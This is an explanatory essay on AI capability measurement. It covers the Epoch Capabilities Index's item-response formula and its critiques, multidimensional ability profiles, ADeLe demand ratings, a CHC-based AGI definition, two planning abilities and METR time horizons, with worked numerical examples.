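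The pure contingent explanation also has a problem. It implies that correlations should shrink towards zero among models of similar age and budget, but they stayed at 0.48 on average after Kearns removed the effect of size and at 0.71 after Krakauer removed the time trend. Nobody has removed size, time, data quality and developer skill all at once, so a defender can still attribute the remaining correlation to some companies being better at everything.

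If AI systems have several abilities, benchmark names are a poor guide to what those abilities are. Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks and refitted their statistical models, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. Some of the patterns that remain after accounting for the general factor therefore span benchmarks with different names, and a factor that loads on a "reasoning" benchmark does not necessarily represent reasoning.

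## Putting all benchmarks on one scale

Factor analysis works best on a table where every model has a score on every benchmark. Real tables are full of gaps, because a benchmark separates models only within a limited range of ability. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was a much better model. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading.

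*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) spans these gaps with a scale that gives every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, both in the same units. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers worked on it. Epoch AI keeps a version of the scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), computed from 41 benchmarks.

### The curve behind the index

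The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a small range of capability. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow slope. Psychologists call this kind of formula an item response model. They usually apply it to single questions, whereas the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item.

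Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1.

| Capability | α(C − D) | Predicted score | Gain from the step before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0 | 50% | |
| 160 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 170 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 180 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

Each step of 10 on the scale adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, but the gain in benchmark score shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7. Scores near the ceiling are therefore a poor measure of capability. An error of one percentage point in the score shifts the estimated capability by 0.4 at 150 and by 2.2 at 180. The capability estimates for the newest models depend mostly on the few benchmarks that are still hard for them.

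### How overlapping models link the benchmarks

Two models can be scored on the same scale without taking the same test if other models link their tests. Suppose an easy benchmark has a known difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, while a hard benchmark's difficulty and slope are unknown.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 50% | not tested | 130 |
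| Middle 1 | 73% | 12% | 140 |
| Middle 2 | 88% | 27% | 150 |
| New | not tested | 73% | 170 |

The easy benchmark puts the two middle models at 140 and 150. On the hard benchmark, they score 12% and 27%, which correspond to log-odds of about −2 and −1. A 10-point increase in capability therefore raises the log-odds by one unit, so the hard benchmark also has a slope of 0.1. A 50% score corresponds to log-odds of 0, one unit above the better middle model's, so the benchmark's difficulty is 160. The new model scores 73%, or log-odds of about 1, which puts it at 170, 40 points above the old one.

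Real scores are noisy, and the benchmarks' difficulties aren't known in advance. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Their data held 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped any model with three or fewer scores. The formula doesn't include release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force newer models to rank higher.

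The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. If every model so far has scored close to zero on a test, all the data lie on the flat start of the curve, and many difficulty estimates fit them almost equally well. According to the paper, its estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high.

### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences C − D, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

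The paper fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For its public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points, and a score of 0 corresponds to about 87 on the ECI.

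Percentages of an ECI score are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 scores 66% higher than GPT-4 in the paper's units (2.65 against 1.60) but 19% higher on the ECI (150 against 126). Comparing gaps is safer, because changing the zero or the unit doesn't alter the ratio between two gaps. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 ECI points apart, and some readers may find it easiest to measure later progress in multiples of that gap.

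### How well one number predicts scores

Once the curves are fitted, a model's capability alone gives a predicted score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues compared these predictions with the real scores using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the benchmark's average score. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

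These figures are good, but they somewhat overstate how well the index fits. The team fitted the curves to the same scores, and the models span years of progress, which raises R² for the same reason it raises correlations. In Zhu's stricter test on hidden benchmarks, a simple average still predicted 77% of the variation.

The paper also checked the scale against the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on tasks it has timed people doing. The team fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then predicted the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, did worse than guessing the average, even though METR's tasks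 are mostly about software.

On the fitted line, time horizons double with each increase of 0.19 in the paper's units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI's figure is roughly 5 points. Both measures rise with release date, so they would agree to some extent even if they had little else in common.

The prediction errors also have a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. This pattern matches the Claudiness contrast but doesn't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI found Claudiness in largely the same data.

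A single number describes narrow systems least well. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) even if it is very capable in its own field. AlphaGo would be an extreme case if it could be scored on the index.

### The pace and the frontier

The best score on the index has risen steadily, and faster since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At 14 points a year, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about 20 months.

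| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

These scores come from data as of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI calculates the intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. The two models that fix the scale have no interval. At the top, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point and a half of each other. These gaps are small compared with the intervals, so the order of the four models means little.

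GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June, gives 165.3 for the day OpenAI began releasing Astra, so the new record was almost exactly what the trend predicted.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, at the upper edge of the 90% range that Epoch AI's trend gave for that month. But the site lists GPT-4 at 122, four points lower than in the September data. The two sets of scores may therefore not be comparable, so 174 is not yet good evidence of another acceleration.

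The evidence for the earlier acceleration is stronger, though not conclusive. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 and estimates that the best score then began to grow 90% faster. Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. But when they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

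### What a point measures

Critics of the index accept that it ranks models sensibly but object to how it spaces them. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this spacing comes from the logistic curve, and that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well.

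Benchmark scores don't determine whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially. If we replace every capability C with K = e^(C/20), do the same to every difficulty, and rewrite the curves to match, all the predicted scores stay the same. But a frontier that gained 14 points a year on the old scale doubles every year on the new one.

The unit of capability would have a clear meaning if all benchmarks had the same slope. An extra point would then add the same amount to the log-odds of success on each benchmark, much as an extra 100 Elo points improve a chess player's odds by the same factor against every opponent. But the slopes in the ECI differ. If an AI model scored 50% on two benchmarks, one with a slope of 0.1 and the other with a slope of 0.2, gaining 10 points of capability would raise its scores to 73% and 88%. Even with equal slopes, the unit would measure success at answering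 benchmark questions, not the ability behind it.

School testing has a similar problem. To follow children over several years, psychologists combine tests of increasing difficulty into one scale. Depending on the method they use, the children's progress seems to speed up or slow down with age. The psychologists may have thousands of pupils' answers to hundreds of questions, far more data than the ECI has.

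The objection matters more for some uses of the scale than for others. According to the essay, ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, so a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. Forecasters can also justify using the scale because the frontier has followed fairly straight lines on it, and they can extend a line and convert the result back into expected benchmark scores. The points needn't measure equal amounts of capability for this to work, though the line must stay straight. Statements such as "AI improved as much in 2025 as in the two years before" are much weaker, because they depend on the choice of curve.

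### Who sets the weights

Epoch AI doesn't assign weights to the benchmarks by hand, but choosing which benchmarks to include has much the same effect, as it does with a plain average. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, and they think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They note that anyone who disagrees with their selection can rerun the method on other benchmarks or give some of them more weight, as long as enough models have scores on them. Users can therefore adapt the index to their own purposes, but each reasonable list of benchmarks gives its own general scale.

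Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, and some train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running many of the tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but it can do less about training aimed at a benchmark. There is some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models do more of this training. If so, their models are further behind the leading ones than the index shows.

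The choice of benchmarks also matters for the 2024 acceleration. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks these models do best. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the new tests weighted the scale towards the new models' strengths. It finds that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which is consistent with this.

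Epoch AI points to a similar acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in METR's time horizon. The essay responds that METR's measure also combines an easier set of tasks with a harder one, and that progress sped up near the point where the two sets meet. It calls its own case far from conclusive. Reasoning training may well have sped up progress on hard reasoning tasks, which would be real progress even if it did not extend to everything else. The disagreement is over how much of the speed-up to call general.

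Adding more varied benchmarks, which seems the obvious remedy, can make the overall ranking of models less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) compares a collection of tasks to an election in which each task is a voter that ranks the models. The more the tasks' rankings differed, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking.

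Suppose model A scores 80% on one test and 50% on another, while model B scores 70% and 58%. A leads on average, 65% to 64%. The second test has 100 questions, and its makers then remove 30 that both models answered correctly. Those questions gave no evidence about which model was better. But A now has 20 of the remaining 70 right (29%) and B has 28 (40%), so B leads on average, 55% to 54.3%. If A had been ahead on both tests, it would have kept its lead after any such change.

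A collection of near-identical tests would rank models very stably, but only on one narrow ability. A varied collection covers more of what people mean by "general", but how it orders closely matched models depends on unimportant details. This trade-off has little effect on comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, because most benchmarks show the same large gaps between models. It matters a good deal when comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, which are two points apart and lead in different subjects.

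### When the index itself changes

A model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks, can drop when the company revises the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at its launch on 9 June. On 1 September, it listed the same model at 62 and the new Fable 5.1 at 66, the index's highest score to date. Within a week, the company had moved to version 4.3 of the index. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra then shared the lead at 53, a figure taken from a comparison of the two by Improvado, a software vendor.

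Fable 5.1 scored 13 points lower on the new version, although the model had not got any worse. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed in points, from 5 on 1 September to 6 on the new version, but as a percentage it grew from 8% to 13%. The 6-point lead is inferred from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which puts Astra 6 points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1.

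Fable 5.2 later topped the index at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Comparing that score with the 66 of 1 September would make Anthropic's newer model look weaker. Globaia switched its chart of progress since 2023 from the index to the ECI because version 5 of the index re-scored only the newest models.

Epoch AI refits all models together whenever it adds data, so even models that nobody tests any more get a score on the current scale. Refitting also shifts old scores slightly. Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in one of Epoch AI's datasets and 153.1 in its data of September 2026. A shift of about one point matters little over several years, but it is half the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1, so a close comparison needs both scores from the same edition.

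## Scoring several abilities separately

A profile gives a model a separate score for each of several abilities, so unlike a single index score, it can show where GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and where it is behind. To build a profile, somebody first has to choose the abilities or a procedure for finding them.

### Separate scores for software, mathematics and cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a SWE ECI for software engineering, a Math ECI and a Cyber ECI, each computed from the benchmarks that Epoch AI files under that subject. Epoch AI grouped the benchmarks by topic, rather than using a statistical test to decide whether mathematics, for example, counts as one ability.

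Epoch AI calculates a model's Math ECI by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and finding the capability that best fits the model's scores on the mathematics benchmarks alone. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have slopes of 0.1 and difficulties of 150 and 170, and a model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. The formula gives those scores for a capability of 160, so the model's Math ECI is 160.

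If the same model has a general ECI of 155, it does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model at 160, but worse elsewhere. Because the general score already includes the mathematics results, the model's level on everything else is somewhat below 155. These scores are all relative to other AI models, so a Math ECI above a model's SWE ECI doesn't mean that its mathematics would impress a mathematician more than its code would impress a programmer.

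Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Anthropic's Claude have a SWE ECI above their general ECI, while their Math ECI tends to be below it. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math ECI within a point of their general ECI. The overall finding fits the "Claudiness" pattern, but it draws on much of the same data.

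Epoch AI warns against comparing the Math ECI and the SWE ECI over time to see which rises faster, because its method makes every subject rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Suppose that while the general ECI rises by 10 points, typical scores go from 27% to 73% on a mathematics benchmark and from 38% to 62% on a software benchmark. In log-odds, the mathematics scores rise twice as much. But the general index also gives the mathematics benchmark twice the slope, 0.2 compared with 0.1, and dividing each rise by its slope gives 10 points in both cases. The subject ECIs can still reveal a one-off jump, or a developer whose models go from weak to strong in a subject.

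Some of these scores are based on very little data. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in a subject, compared with four for the general index. It estimates uncertainty by redrawing each model's benchmarks at random, with replacement. When there are only two, half of the draws contain the same benchmark twice. With so few benchmarks, a gap of a few points may reflect a quirk of one test.

The general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and refitted the whole index before computing the Cyber ECI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview therefore has a Cyber ECI but no general one.

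Subject labels can also divide abilities more finely than the data support. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 4,272 open models a separate score for each of 56 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from high-school history to professional law. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.916. The smallest subject has only 91 questions, so chance can easily move a model's score on it by five percentage points. The team therefore estimated the scores for all subjects together, pulling each subject's ranking of the models towards a shared one. This reduces noise but may hide a model's real strength in one subject.

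The correlation of 0.916 probably overstates how closely scores in different subjects are related. About 98% of the models were community-made variants, mostly of a few closely related base models. The models ranged from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and every subject used the same four-option format. Even so, most of the 56 subject scores add little information to an overall MMLU score.

### Four axes from a statistical fit

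Researchers can also derive the axes from the scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first added human test-takers to the one-dimensional index. It then wanted more axes, partly to make clear that AI models do not exceed experts at everything, and its next version, from August 2026, has four.

A single capability axis cannot describe both people and AI models. People with PhDs in other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best AI model scored 95%. Yet most people do well on abstract visual puzzles that many models do badly on. In a one-dimensional formula, the person or model with the higher capability has the higher predicted score on every benchmark, so the formula cannot produce both results.

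A multidimensional item response model gives each test-taker several abilities. With four of them, the expected score on benchmark b is

g_b + (1 − g_b) · σ(a_b1·θ_1 + a_b2·θ_2 + a_b3·θ_3 + a_b4·θ_4 − d_b).

The θs are the test-taker's four abilities. The loadings a_b1 to a_b4 set how much each ability counts on this benchmark, and none can be negative. The difficulty is d_b, σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, and g_b is the score from pure guessing.

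Because the formula adds the abilities up, a strong one can make up for a weak one. Statisticians call such a formula compensatory. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and loadings of 1 on puzzle-solving, 0.5 on scientific knowledge and 0 on the rest. A model with 1 unit of puzzle-solving and 0 of knowledge reaches a weighted sum of 1, and so does a model with 0 units of puzzle-solving and 2 of knowledge. The formula predicts a score of 50% for both, or 62.5% if each question has four options to guess from.

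The computer estimated the loadings, and the researchers chose the number of axes and named them after the benchmarks that defined them most purely.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid Intelligence | abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-2 | above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath | above every human group |
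| Agentic Capabilities | long tasks in software and freelance work | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | older question-answering tests | unknown |

The last column is based on six of the ten runs of the fit. The lead in science is less impressive than it looks. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, the best model scored 81% and chemists with doctorates scored 43%, but no chemist is expected to remember the entire field. The researchers think the axis reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Legacy QA may not be an ability at all. The benchmarks that define it most purely were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the axis may largely reflect when developers stopped using them.

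Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit these scores equally well. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes.

The team therefore added two prior assumptions, which influence the estimates before any scores are used. One requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee to be at least as good as one of its members. The other nudges each AI model above its predecessor in the same family, with a larger nudge if more time has passed. The runs all produced the same four axes only when the team used both assumptions.

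The nudge builds some improvement into the results, which matters for anyone asking whether abilities improve together. The researchers acknowledge that on Legacy QA, the estimates for recent models come from this assumption rather than from test results. Those estimates are therefore not evidence that newer models are better at those tasks.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups lower on Agentic Capabilities and higher on Fluid Intelligence than the other six did. In those four runs, the best AI models have not yet reached the average person on Fluid Intelligence but will soon pass every human group on Agentic Capabilities. In the other six, the models have already passed the average person on Fluid Intelligence but don't reach the level of a committee of experts on Agentic Capabilities until mid-2027. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. More human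 results would help most on Agentic Capabilities, where the human placements depend on a few measurements.

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-axis version did. The comparison included people and puzzles that people find easy, so some of the advantage probably comes from telling people and machines apart. The result is therefore weaker evidence that AI models differ from each other in four ways.

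### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) chose which abilities to measure before looking at any model's answers. They adapted their list from research on people, animals and machines, and wrote instructions for rating how much of each ability a question requires. They call the method ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

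It has 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. That question may rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

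The team applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the nearly 290,000 levels because people would have taken far too long. On a sample of questions, its ratings had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 with the consensus of five human raters, depending on the scale.

To find a model's ability on a scale, the team takes the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the demand level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, so it would fail about half the questions at that level and more of the harder ones.

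An ability therefore doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions, as an average score does. Llama answered 62% of those natural-science questions correctly. If the testers included the hardest ones 500 times, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would stay the same. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change the ability either, though it can change an ECI score. The ability does depend on the rating instructions and how GPT-4o applies them, so a different rater might produce somewhat different abilities.

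The ratings also help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's 18 demand levels and its guessability. They measured the program's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

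| AI model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

These figures come from a later account by the ADeLe Team. The small drop on unseen tasks is the more impressive result. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, built a multidimensional item response model that learned its axes from the wording of questions. It predicted well which new questions a given model would get right when they came from a familiar benchmark, but its predictions fell much closer to chance on an unfamiliar one. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results can't be compared directly, but ADeLe's rated demands seem to carry over to unfamiliar tasks better than learned axes.

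Good predictions do not prove that the 18 abilities are separate, because length, unfamiliarity and guessability contribute a good deal to those predictions. Some demands also tend to occur together, and two pairs of scales correlate above 0.8.

The evidence on what raises each ability is more informative. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, learning new concepts and understanding other minds. If all these abilities depended on one underlying ability, size and reasoning should improve the same ones. But the team, like Hardy and colleagues, compared finished models, so the evidence is only observational.

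The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks measure the abilities their designers claim, a property called construct validity. On nine of them, no claimed ability passed. The standard is demanding because a benchmark must cover a claimed ability at a range of levels. Still, an axis labelled "reasoning" may contain many questions that mostly require other abilities.

The published version covers only text, and its models date from early 2025 or earlier. Its authors say it needs updating for today's stronger models and for agents.

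### Ten human abilities

The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis finds abilities from the differences between test-takers, so it misses any ability that every model has or every model lacks. A list drawn from human psychology can include abilities that no AI system has yet.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems in ten domains of ability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of tests taken by people. Each domain counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

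| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

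Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points gained. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Factor analysis of these two models could not have identified that ability, because their scores on it are the same.

The profile is now dated. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still gave scores only for these two models. The definition lists kinds of tasks rather than providing an automatic benchmark. Anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do the tasks, so two testers may give the same model different scores.

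Researchers who base a measure on human abilities must still choose which ones to include. One version of CHC theory lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but gives half the total weight to sensing and movement. A system with perfect cognitive scores but no ability to sense or move would score 50% on that measure.

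*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the ten domains offer one important safeguard. Psychologists established the structure before anyone argued about AGI, so a developer cannot later narrow the list to suit its product. However, the tests were adapted and the weights chosen specifically for AI.

A more basic concern is that CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and the abilities of AI systems may vary in other ways. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative for AI, yet each counts for 10 points in the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to use human categories when measuring how close AI is to people, but a weaker reason to use them when studying which AI abilities improve together.

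Other critics accept the domains but object to averaging their scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed still adds 9 points to its overall score, even though a system that cannot retain anything new hardly seems generally intelligent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise weak domains to different degrees:

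M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_10^p)/10)^(1/p).

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average of the domain scores s. As p falls, low scores drag the result down further, and as p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product. Fourati's final score averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with 27% and 58% on the ordinary average. (He gives GPT-5 one point more than the table above.)

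The penalty is partly arbitrary. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, which has one zero. Making the tiny number a thousand times larger would double that result to 32%, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. Fourati also notes that his 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but the two measures are unrelated and their percentages have no common unit. He is right to object to hiding a zero in an average, and publishing the ten scores separately solves that problem without a new formula.

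On their podcast, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender reject any attempt to define and measure intelligence, which Hanna calls "a eugenic project at its root". The objection concerns the history and purpose of intelligence testing, and it would apply to a ten-part score as much as to a single number.

### Two abilities within planning

In the AGI definition, planning is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that planning itself contains two abilities. They tested 11 open models on 1,040 problems of eight types, under up to three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step, and working as an agent that keeps notes in files.

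The researchers compared item response models with one to four abilities, without assigning problems to abilities in advance, and settled on two. They call one operational reasoning, or working out what actions are possible now and what each would change. The other is structural enumeration, or working out which situations are reachable at all and what every successful plan must pass through. A delivery planner uses operational reasoning to see that a van can be loaded now, and structural enumeration to see that every route to an island includes the ferry.

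The preferred formula multiplies two chances of success instead of adding the abilities. Suppose a model's ability exceeds a problem's difficulty by 3 units in operational reasoning but falls 1 unit short in structural enumeration. Its separate chances of success are 95% and 27%, so its chance of solving the problem is 26%. A model that exceeds both difficulties by 1 unit has a 53% chance. An additive formula would give both models 88%, since each model's margins sum to 2.

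The multiplying formula with two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a single ability. A formula that added the two abilities did no better than a single ability, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. But their additive formula weights both abilities equally on every problem, so it depends only on their sum, which is a single number, and could hardly have done better than a single ability. A fairer comparison would let the weights differ between problems, as the four-axis formula does.

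The separation of the two abilities is better supported. Operational reasoning improved with model size and with step-by-step reasoning, while structural enumeration barely changed. Averaging the two scores would show steady progress in "planning" and hide the lack of progress in structural enumeration.

The researchers also gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a complete list of reachable situations. Its accuracy on one type of reachability problem rose from 57% to 70%. When the model instead had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly. The model was apparently much better at using such a list than at making one. But the complete list barely helped on the other two types of structural problem, so "structural enumeration" may itself cover more than one difficulty.

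Huang and colleagues tested only models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, and did not include leading commercial systems such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Structural enumeration might improve in larger models or with different training.

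## Speed of progress in different domains

In the planning tests, larger models were better at operational reasoning but hardly better at structural enumeration. Progress may be just as uneven between whole domains, such as mathematics, computer use and driving, but each domain has its own measures. If, in one year, the best mathematics score rose from 40% to 60% and a self-driving car doubled the distance it covered between human takeovers, those figures wouldn't show which domain had improved faster. Epoch AI's subject scores don't show this either, because its method makes scores in every subject rise at the same overall pace.

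METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. A proof, a spreadsheet or a drive can each take an hour, so human time is a common unit for very different domains.

### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system several times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula, which we can rearrange as

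ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the system's horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β, which averages about 0.6 on METR's software tasks. For a system with a horizon of one hour, that slope gives:

| Task length | Doublings above the horizon | Log-odds | Chance of success |
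| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | −2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | 3 | −1.8 | 14% |

The same system would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Its 80% horizon is therefore a fifth of its 50% horizon.

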